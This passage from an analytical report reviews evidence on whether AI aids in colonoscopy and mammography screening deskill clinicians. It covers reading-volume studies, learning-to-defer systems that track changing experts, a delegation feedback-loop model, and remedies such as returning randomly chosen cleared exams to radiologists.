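Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, tested 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller fall is still possible. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the AI, and their results without it were no worse afterwards than before.

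Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped. Any harm might therefore be temporary, which would fit reliance on an aid better than a lasting loss of skill. But the experienced doctors in their study did an average of 174 examinations each after they stopped using AI, so a bad first week or two would barely show in their overall results.

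The experienced Norwegians may also have had less reason to rely on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. Some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing. The two studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one ignores polyps under five millimetres. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss tiny adenomas, the Polish detection rate would fall while the Norwegian measure would stay the same.

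*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. This resembles the Polish arrangement because the doctors kept switching between working with and without AI. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and its analysis covered 2,356 patients examined with AI and the same number of similar patients examined without it. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving even without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

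The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons, and this improvement could hide some harm caused by the AI.

The patients examined with and without AI may have been less similar than they seemed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. It argues that the cancers, at about two centimetres on average, were too large for the AI to have made much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way nobody had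 measured. If so, the patients examined without AI may also have had more adenomas, which would make the doctors' unaided detection look better than it was.

The Polish result therefore still has no clear replication. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The review lists seasonal variation among the other possible explanations for the Polish result.

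### An AI that points and an AI that takes cases away

Even with the AI on, doctors in these studies still had to examine the whole bowel of every patient, including the many who turned out to have nothing wrong. The Polish study therefore provides evidence about the effects of relying on an aid, but almost none about what happens to experts who stop seeing routine cases.

A rule-out device that only clears exams gives a radiologist no marks to rely on when reading the rest, so the explanation for the Polish result gives no reason to expect worse readings of those exams. But the radiologist gets no practice on the exams that the device clears. The Polish doctors had an aid that routing need not provide, and they kept the routine practice that routing removes, so their six-point fall is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of routing.

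Some systems both clear exams and mark suspicious areas, as the AI in Córdoba did. Radiologists who had worked with it for months might search less actively without its marks and be out of practice at reading the exams it had been clearing.

A 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues comes closer to routing, because software had taken over whole tasks. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes the study. For more than a decade, the accountants had used an automated system that didn't involve AI. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This suggests that professionals can lose routine skills when a machine does the work for years, but the study gives no rate of loss that would apply to reading mammograms.

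The same article reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task with or without an AI assistant. On a later quiz about the task, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The quiz tested what the engineers had learned from new work, not whether they had lost existing skills.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinics schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, and track doctors' results with and without it separately. Under routing, radiologists would read the full list on an AI-off day, which would test them in the fallback role and let them practise it. To test whether routing itself weakens their skill, a trial would have to randomise radiologists instead of dates. Some would keep reading every exam while others read only what the AI left them, and after several months both groups would read the same full list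 without AI.

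## Radiologists' reading volume and the normal cases they learn from

AI triage in Córdoba cut the number of readings by 63.6%. With that cut, a radiologist who used to read 6,000 exams a year would read about 2,200, unless fewer colleagues shared the work. At Córdoba's rates, about 48 of the original 6,000 exams would show cancer, as would about 46 of the remaining 2,200. Nearly all of the roughly 3,800 exams the radiologist no longer read would be of healthy women.

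Radiologists may still have learned something from those exams. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, cite research suggesting that expert radiologists notice where an image departs from their mental picture of a normal one, rather than scanning it systematically. Teaching collections consist mostly of abnormal images, so doctors have to form much of that picture at work. A radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* complained that academic training rarely covers how to read normal cases.

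### Practice sets with more or fewer normal images

In a randomised trial published in 2012, Martin Pusic, Kathy Boutis and colleagues gave learners practice sets of X-rays with different shares of abnormal images. According to Boutis and colleagues, learners who practised on more normal images later missed more fractures, and sets with 50% to 70% abnormal images worked best.

This seems to suggest that normal images teach little, but people who have seen few fractures in practice may also expect few in the test, like the baggage searchers whose targets were rare. *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, a later experiment with medical students, was based on the hypothesis that changing the share of normal images raises either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. If so, training on a set with many fractures makes people more ready to report a fracture, which helps in a test with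 many fractures but causes false alarms in a clinic with few.

The trial also used case mixes very different from a screening list. Even after routing in Córdoba, about 98% of the exams left for radiologists showed no cancer. Radiologists there would still read many normal exams, but few of those would be easy.

An experiment on hip fractures comes closer to that situation. In it, 139 students with no medical background trained on X-rays and were told after each answer whether they were right. The more able students matched the accuracy of qualified radiologists in less than an hour. But students learned less when the training set contained extra images of the kinds they found difficult. Easy cases therefore seem to help beginners, though an hour's training is weak evidence about radiologists with years of practice.

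### Busier readers recall fewer healthy women

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) analysed the work of 759 readers in the English breast screening programme, who read 6.1 million women's mammograms over three years. Busier readers recalled fewer women and found just as many cancers.

| Exams read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled women who had cancer |
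|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* reports that a Norwegian study of 121 radiologists found much the same. Radiologists who read 100 exams a year wrongly flagged 5.3% of healthy women, compared with 3.6% for those who read 10,000. Sensitivity rose only from 87% to 90%. Above 10,000 exams the detection rate fell, but few radiologists read that many.

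Diana Buist and colleagues (2011) compared the yearly reading volume of 120 US radiologists with their results the following year, using about 784,000 screening mammograms. On average, the radiologists caught 85.2% of cancers and wrongly recalled 9.1% of healthy women. Those with the lowest volumes had significantly more false positives, but the share of cancers caught did not differ significantly with volume. Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read* describes a simulation in which raising the US minimum to 1,000 screening exams a year would spare more than 71,000 women a year a false-positive work-up.

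*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared radiologists who read the same images. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms had about the same sensitivity as the 21 who did (84% and 85%), but lower specificity (56% and 66%).

Practice is thus linked mainly to recalling fewer healthy women. If routing easy cases to AI weakens radiologists' skill, the first sign should be more false recalls when they have to read a full list again.

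The English figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If reading volume fully explained the pattern, a reader who went from 6,000 exams a year to 2,200 would recall about 5.8% of women on an ordinary list instead of 5.1%. That is six or seven more women per 1,000, with no extra cancers found.

### Why a reader with fewer exams may not get worse

These studies compare different readers with each other, and none reduced a reader's volume to measure the effect. The English study offers three explanations for its result: reading many mammograms may improve accuracy, programmes may give more work to readers who are already accurate, or busy readers may do better because they have longer sessions and specificity tends to improve during a session. The English database also did not record years of experience, which could affect both volume and accuracy. Buist compared one year's volume with the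 next year's results, but this does not separate the effect of volume from the reader's ability, because a naturally good reader is likely to be good in both years.

A low-volume reader also differs from a radiologist who reads only the exams retained after AI has filtered out the easy ones. At Córdoba's cancer rate, someone who reads 2,200 unselected exams a year sees about 18 cancers, compared with 46 for someone who reads 2,200 retained exams. The radiologist reading retained exams may also have read 60,000 exams before AI was introduced. In Norway, radiologists who had read 500 screening exams wrongly flagged 6.7% of healthy women, compared with 3.6% for those who had read 20,000. If the benefit of that experience lasts, the English pattern overstates the harm to established radiologists. But low-volume readers still see easy exams, so the pattern could also understate the harm.

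Reading volume is a weak guide to an individual radiologist's performance. In the slides *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures*, Buist concludes that volume explained little of the variation between US radiologists and that the mix of exams mattered more.

A better study would follow the same readers as their volume changed. The English database collects each reader's results over rolling three-year periods, so researchers could study those who went part-time or took on more work. Even then, the change in volume would involve both easy and hard exams, whereas routing easy cases to AI takes away only the easy ones.

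### How many readers should share what is left

Programmes set minimum volumes to keep readers in practice, and the minimums differ about tenfold. The US electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires 960 exams in 24 months, or 480 a year. *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*, updated in August 2025, repeats England's national minimum of 5,000 a year, of which up to 1,000 can be mammograms of women with symptoms. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest between 3,500 and 11,000 a year but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Most Canadian provinces require 1,000, and British Columbia requires 2,500, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*.

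A radiologist left with 2,200 exams after routing would easily meet the US minimum but fall well short of the English and European ones. The programme could restore each radiologist's volume by using fewer readers. The table shows the options for a programme with ten readers who each read 6,000 exams before routing.

| Arrangement | Exams each per year | Cancers among them | Exams each if the AI were withdrawn |
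|---|---|---|---|
| Ten readers, no AI | 6,000 | 48 | – |
| Ten readers, with AI | 2,180 | 46 | 6,000 |
| Six readers, with AI | 3,640 | 77 | 10,000 |
| Four readers, with AI | 5,460 | 116 | 15,000 |

Six readers would satisfy the European guidelines, and four would satisfy the English rule. Those four would get plenty of practice and see more than twice as many cancers as before, but the programme would no longer have the spare readers it needed as a fallback. If the AI had to be withdrawn for a long period, each of the four would have to read at a rate of 15,000 exams a year, far above the European maximum.

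Strict volume minimums can also reduce the number of readers. Group Health Research Institute warned that a higher US minimum might lead low-volume radiologists to stop reading mammograms, leaving women with less access to screening. In England, the guidance on home reporting already describes a shortage of radiologists and radiographers.

The programme could instead keep all ten readers and give them some of the exams the AI had cleared. To reach 5,000, each would need about 2,800 of these a year, or roughly three-quarters of the readings the AI had saved them. Reaching 3,500 would take about a third. Easy exams are quick to read, so reading them would use a smaller share of the time saved. Only this arrangement gives radiologists back the kind of exam they have lost, since the four readers in the table meet the English minimum without reading any cleared exams.

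### Trainees who never learn the routine cases

Experienced radiologists who lose some skill have a good chance of recovering it, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Trainees who start after the AI arrives may never acquire the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling". Wu points out that an experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal studies and thousands of abnormal ones, and that a trainee who relies on AI from the beginning may not build the same intuition.

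At a European radiology congress, Annemiek Snoeckx of Antwerp University Hospital described a similar fear, that trainees will not learn to recognise patterns if the software flags everything (AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting*). Wu's remedy is to have trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's output. That works for an AI that marks images, but trainees never see the exams that a rule-out device clears, so the clinic would have to set some of those aside for teaching.

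Training might take years longer if trainees read fewer exams. In the Norwegian data, false positives fell steeply over a radiologist's first 20,000 screening exams. A trainee who reads 6,000 a year would reach that number in a little over three years, but one who reads 2,200 would need about nine.

Radiologists would still see almost as many cancers per year as before. In *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, an editorial on the Norwegian study, Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019) suggest that radiologists may learn to detect cancers and to avoid false alarms through two separate processes. If they are right, trainees under routing could learn to find cancer as quickly as they do now but continue to recall too many healthy women for years. Auditors might miss this, because a harder case mix can also raise the recall rate on the exams radiologists still read.

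The nine-year estimate is probably too pessimistic. Less accurate Norwegian radiologists may have stopped reading before reaching 20,000 exams, which would make experience look more valuable than it is. The exams left to radiologists are also harder, and may teach an advanced trainee more than easy ones. *Is resident case volume a good indicator of clinical performance* reports that trainee radiologists in Pittsburgh did best after about 16,000 cases of all kinds, and worse with many more or many fewer.

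Current US rules require a doctor to read at least 240 mammograms under supervision within six months to qualify. A trainee reading 2,200 a year would reach 240 in about six weeks, so the requirement would not slow them down.

### Does a list with more cancers teach more?

Rosenberg and Seidenwurm think the main obstacle to learning is the shortage of cancers, since an ordinary screening list has only three to five per 1,000 exams. They propose adding known cancers to radiologists' lists or giving them practice sets with many cancers, which could shorten training. They also want minimum volume requirements to include a number of cancers detected. By that measure, routing barely harms the radiologist who goes from 48 cancers a year to 46, and it helps one who reads retained exams from several sites.

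Some evidence from practice supports them. In Buist's 2011 study, cancer detection was highest among radiologists for whom at least one mammogram in five was diagnostic, meaning done because the woman had symptoms or an abnormal earlier result. In *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014) looked at 96 radiologists who differed in how many follow-up examinations they did on women they had recalled themselves. Such examinations show a radiologist whether the recall was justified.

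| Follow-ups of own recalls per year | Sensitivity | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 3.1 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 4.5 |

Buist and colleagues think that the feedback may improve radiologists' performance. But d′, which measures the ability to tell cancers from healthy exams, is about 2.4 in both groups. This suggests that the second group had a more liberal threshold for recall, not better discrimination. The number of cancers found also exaggerates the benefit, because the second group had more cancers to find. Dividing the number found by sensitivity implies about 5.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the second group and 3.8 in the first. If the cancer rates were equal, the second group's threshold would produce roughly 120 to 160 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. That is slightly better than the break-even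 point of 162 that Fan and colleagues used.

A list with more cancers may therefore change how readily radiologists recall women without making the radiologists better at telling cancers from normal cases. Tests can hide this difference if they include many abnormal images. Hardy, Flintham and Snaith (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, found that radiographers caught 87.1% of abnormalities in a specially constructed test and 78.5% in one that matched their normal workload, with similar specificity. They concluded that tests with many abnormal images overestimate people's ability to find abnormalities.

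### Proposals from professional bodies

The European guidelines do not adjust their suggested reading volume for AI. They favour two readers with AI support over two without it. They advise against replacing two readers with one reader and an AI, which is a smaller change than letting an AI clear exams with no reader. If programmes followed this advice, each radiologist would keep roughly the same volume and still see easy exams.

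The European Society of Breast Imaging is more open to replacing readers. In its recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) say that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found, and that radiologists should remain free to overrule the AI. Radiologists cannot do that for exams that a rule-out device clears.

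In February 2026, Britain's Society of Radiographers, Royal College of Radiologists and Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine jointly called for consistent regulation and a properly trained and funded workforce, according to the Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026). Wu's more specific proposals for training include, besides independent reading, showing trainees cases where the AI was wrong and using AI to find patterns in each trainee's mistakes. A clinic could apply both ideas to cleared exams by mixing the few that later turned out to contain cancer with the many that did not.

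## Deferral systems that track a changing expert

A deferral system could change which cases it sends to experts as they get better or worse at their work. Mou and colleagues built one that does this for experts who tire, lose concentration or improve during a working session. It handles these changes well, but it gets almost no information about experts' slow loss of skill on the cases it doesn't send them.

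### A rule that depends on the time

The standard rule passes a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. The AI's chance of being right is the probability it gives to its most likely answer. In the new version, the expert's chance also depends on when the case arrives:

expert's chance of being right on this case at this time ≥ AI's chance of being right on this case

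Suppose an AI gives its reading of an X-ray an 88% chance of being right, and a radiologist is right about such X-rays 95% of the time in the morning but only 80% late in the afternoon. The AI should pass the X-ray to the radiologist in the morning and keep it late in the afternoon. Tracking the time helps only when the radiologist is more accurate than the AI at some hours and less accurate at others. If the radiologist's accuracy fell only from 99% to 90%, the AI should pass on the X-ray at any hour.

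To apply the rule, the AI scores each possible answer and the option to "defer", then picks the option with the highest score. Training raises the score of the correct answer, and raises the "defer" score only on cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores become proportional to the two chances in the rule, so picking the highest score follows the rule.

Mou and colleagues accounted for time in two ways. The simpler version has a separate "defer" score for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which takes the cases in order and carries a running summary from one to the next. At each step, it combines that summary with the current image and the expert's last known result, meaning whether the expert was right. The network receives the expert's result on every case during training, but in use it receives results only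 for deferred cases and otherwise keeps the last one it had.

### Three experiments with simulated experts

The first experiment used small photos of everyday objects. Each simulated expert copied the changing accuracy of a real crowd worker who had labelled 200 photos. Of 2,571 workers, 18 had accuracy that dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, and Mou and colleagues picked three of these 18.

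The second used chest X-rays with 14 possible findings. The simulated radiologist got worse over each working day and partly recovered after lunch, a pattern taken from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. In the third, the expert labeled tweets, in sequences of ten, as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. Its accuracy followed one of three invented curves, such as a steady fall from 100% to 55%.

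The table shows how well the AI and expert did together. The X-ray figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and simulated expert | Standard system | Separate score for each step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, late collapse | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photos, brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
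| Photos, improvement then decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions beat the standard system every time. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three crowd workers' actual answers, the recurrent network's advantage was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance.

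The X-ray result is weaker evidence about real radiologists. Changes of a realistic size over the week were too small to alter any deferral decision, so Mou and colleagues ran what they call a stress test, doubling the differences between days and multiplying the swings within each day by three or six. The lack of effect at realistic size suggests that such a system would gain little from tracking ordinary tiredness.

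The expert's recent record also contributed little. In the photo experiment, withholding it lowered the recurrent network's score by at most 0.36 points, because the network had learned when in a session each expert usually declined. The record helped more when an expert departed from that pattern, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. But when the session ran longer than those in training and one expert was also ten points less accurate than expected, the network did 1.6 points worse than the standard system. A loss of skill over months would be a similar departure, because designers have no curve of that decline to train the network on.

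In all three experiments, the simulated expert's accuracy depended only on a case's position in the session. It was the same for easy and hard cases and did not change with the number of cases the expert had received, so routing could not cause the changes that the system was tracking.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy changes with the number of cases they receive. Each deferred case adds one to a running workload, and the simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then tires. A night's rest resets the count. In this model, sending fewer cases after the warm-up protects the expert's accuracy. But experts can also lose skill when they get too few cases of some kind, so a system designed only to prevent fatigue could speed up that loss.

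### Skill that leaves no record

A deferral system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where this feedback is also delayed, because the answer arrives only after the expert has worked through a queue. In breast screening the delay can be much longer, since a missed cancer may not come to light for two years.

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. For the same reason, it can miss a decline on routine cases that it rarely sends to the expert. A radiologist might get better at difficult mammograms, which now fill the day, while getting worse at easy ones. Only the improvement would be recorded, so a system that relied on that record would overestimate how well the radiologist could take over the easy mammograms.

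*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible way AI can harm a learner's skills, because people start to do badly on assessments they used to pass. The decline shows up only if the assessments include the kind of case they have stopped seeing.

### When routing and skill affect each other

Suppose an AI's confidence on a common type of mammogram is 97% and the radiologist reads 98% of them correctly. The deferral rule sends these exams to the radiologist. If the radiologist's measured accuracy slips to 96%, the rule starts assigning them to the AI. The radiologist then gets no more practice on that type and produces no new results, so the system can't correct its estimate even if the drop was only bad luck. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the general loop, in which delegation reduces practice, the unused skill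 weakens, and further delegation becomes more attractive.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put this loop into two equations. A person with skill θ, between 0 and 1, gives a share p of similar tasks to an AI with skill a:

change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, skill rises with tasks done alone and decays with delegated tasks, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, delegation grows at a rate set by the constant κ when the person's expected loss, (1 − θ)², is larger than the AI's.

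If the delegated share is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the share responds to performance, the person ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI becomes fully skilled if they initially delegate less than a third of their tasks, and loses all skill if they delegate more. A better AI makes this loss more likely, and performance may improve for a while before it gets worse.

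A rule-out device with a fixed cut-off resembles the version of the model with a fixed share, while a deferral system that keeps updating its estimate of the expert is closer to the version with two outcomes. Tracking the expert could therefore make a loss of skill worse. But Huang and Vishnoi chose equations that they could analyse and did not fit them to data on people. Their main model also treats all tasks alike, and a radiologist who still reads hundreds of difficult exams is unlikely to end up with no skill.

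### When the AI goes offline

A hypothetical radiologist has a d′ of 2.5 and treats one detected cancer as worth 162 false recalls, the value Fan and colleagues used. Before routing, a radiologist using the best threshold for the stream of 1,000 exams finds 90% of the cancers and recalls 115 healthy women.

An independent AI then clears 600 exams, and the radiologist correctly lowers the threshold by 0.36 standard deviations. The lower threshold produces only about 79 false recalls among the 400 retained exams. Then the AI goes offline, and the radiologist has to read all 1,000 exams with a threshold suited to the 400.

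| Radiologist reading all 1,000 exams | Sensitivity | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before routing, d′ 2.5 | 90% | 115 |
| Lower threshold, d′ still 2.5 | 95% | 199 |
| Lower threshold, d′ down to 2.2 | 91% | 199 |
| Original threshold, d′ down to 2.2 | 84% | 115 |

If only the threshold has moved, the radiologist finds more cancers than before routing but recalls 84 more healthy women. If d′ has also fallen to 2.2, because cancers now look less suspicious to the radiologist while healthy exams look the same, sensitivity is 91%. That is almost the same as before routing, so checking only sensitivity would miss the loss of skill.

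The clinic would soon notice that about 21% of women were being recalled instead of 12%, and would probably ask the radiologist to recall fewer. Returning to the original threshold would bring false recalls back to 115 but lower sensitivity to 84%. The loss of skill would then lead to more missed cancers, while the figures the clinic can see returned to normal.

An auditor could find the loss by calculating d′ from both error rates, but estimating d′ to within 0.3 either way would require about 135 cancers. Finding that many would take about 19,000 ordinary exams, and an emergency would probably be over by then.

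The threshold may not correct itself quickly either. After a block with feedback in which half the skin marks were melanomas, Wolfe's volunteers stayed more willing to say "melanoma" throughout the next block, even when it came hours or days later. Wolfe, who compares this to learning a fact, was surprised because thresholds in his earlier search experiment had seemed to follow the last two or three dozen images. Few of the volunteers were doctors, only one was a dermatologist, and a block had just 80 images, so it is unclear how long a habit a professional formed over many months would last.

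### Sending experts some of the routine cases

A deferral system could send experts a random share of the cases it would normally keep. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) use random choices to keep learning about experts who change. Their algorithm usually takes the highest-scoring option but occasionally picks at random from all the options. These include the possible answers as well as the experts, so a clinic would have to restrict the random choice to who reads the exam.

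Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average loss from not knowing the best rule in advance shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. The experts' accuracy can vary over time in any way, as long as the pattern is fixed before the algorithm makes its random choices. The proof therefore doesn't cover an expert who gets worse because of the routing.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests the same measure for a different purpose, which is to keep people in practice. A system might occasionally give them tasks that it could handle more efficiently itself. For junior staff, the paper proposes that the system track each person's progress and choose tasks just beyond their current ability. It does not test either idea.

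A share of the AI's cases that is large enough to measure changes in an expert may be far too small to keep the expert in practice. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 exams a year might now read only the 2,000 that the AI leaves. If the clinic mixed in a random 5% of the other 3,000, unmarked, the radiologist would read 150 extra exams a year. With the independent AI from the offline example, the radiologist would recall about 17 of these women at the original threshold and about 30 at the lower one, a difference that would be noticeable in most years.

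The clinic would learn almost nothing about missed cancers from the sample, though. The AI clears only one cancer in every 3,000 exams, so the radiologist would see one in the sample about every 20 years. To measure sensitivity, the clinic would have to insert old exams with known cancers, much as airports insert fictional weapons into baggage scans.

Reading 150 exams a year gives a radiologist about three a week for practice, compared with 58 a week before routing. Ten radiologists can pool their samples to make the clinic's estimate more precise, but each needs their own practice, and how much is unknown. Research on skill decay suggests that some use of a skill is better than none, but the pilots who flew by hand more often did not make significantly fewer errors in the simulator. Reading a third of the cleared exams would give the radiologist about 19 a week, which seems more likely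 to help.

Reading these exams would take little time. At the German average of 39 seconds for an exam tagged normal, 150 exams take a little over an hour and a half a year, and 1,000 take about 11 hours. False recalls are the greater problem. In the offline example, a radiologist reading cleared exams would recall roughly 400 to 650 healthy women for each cancer found, well above the maximum of 162 at which a recall was still worthwhile.

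The clinic could avoid most of this harm by having a second radiologist confirm any recall from the sample. It could also use old exams for practice, as airlines use simulators, without affecting any patients. Old exams have known outcomes, so the radiologist could get feedback immediately. However, radiologists who know that an exam is old may read it differently from a live one, so unmarked live exams are a better test of how they read at work.

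The clinic must also select the returned exams at random. If it returned only the cleared exams with the highest scores, it would test only the hardest of the easy cases. Random selection also restores some of the common case types that deferral algorithms tend to withhold from experts.

### Telling experts the base rate, or giving them feedback

Two simpler measures target the threshold. When the AI fails, a clinic could tell its radiologists that the base rate has fallen back from 1.7% to 0.7%. This costs nothing, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two studies where telling participants how likely a target was on each trial did not significantly change the prevalence effect, because participants relied more on their own experience. The novices and experts who judged blood cells for Lyu and colleagues responded to base rates they knew,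 but the drivers who watched hazard videos hardly did.

Feedback has stronger support, because only the blocks with feedback reliably changed the threshold that Wolfe's volunteers used in the next block. Before going back to the full list, radiologists could therefore read a set of old exams with an ordinary base rate and see the right answer after each one.

The timing of feedback may matter. In the data that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every answer had a reliable effect on the shift in threshold, but summaries at the end of a block did not. This is tentative because all the results on summaries came from one publication, but it fits earlier research in which delayed feedback disrupted unconscious learning. Ordinary clinical feedback, which arrives weeks or years later, may therefore do little to reset a threshold.

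Feedback could also push the threshold too far. A set of 80 ordinary exams contains about half a cancer on average, so nearly every mistake the radiologist learned about would be a false recall. *When experience does not promote expertise* advises against using feedback to help security staff catch rare fake IDs, because feedback shifted their threshold when the real and fake IDs were unevenly mixed. A practice set with more cancers would have the opposite effect, so the clinic would have to choose the mix based on which error it most wanted to correct.

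Researchers have tested the effects of telling people the base rate and giving them feedback. Some of the participants were professionals, but none were experts returning to a full caseload after an AI had been handling the easy cases. In these experiments, both interventions mainly moved the decision threshold. A radiologist whose sensitivity (d′) had slipped to 2.2 would probably need to practice on routine exams to regain it, and no trial has established how many exams that would take.
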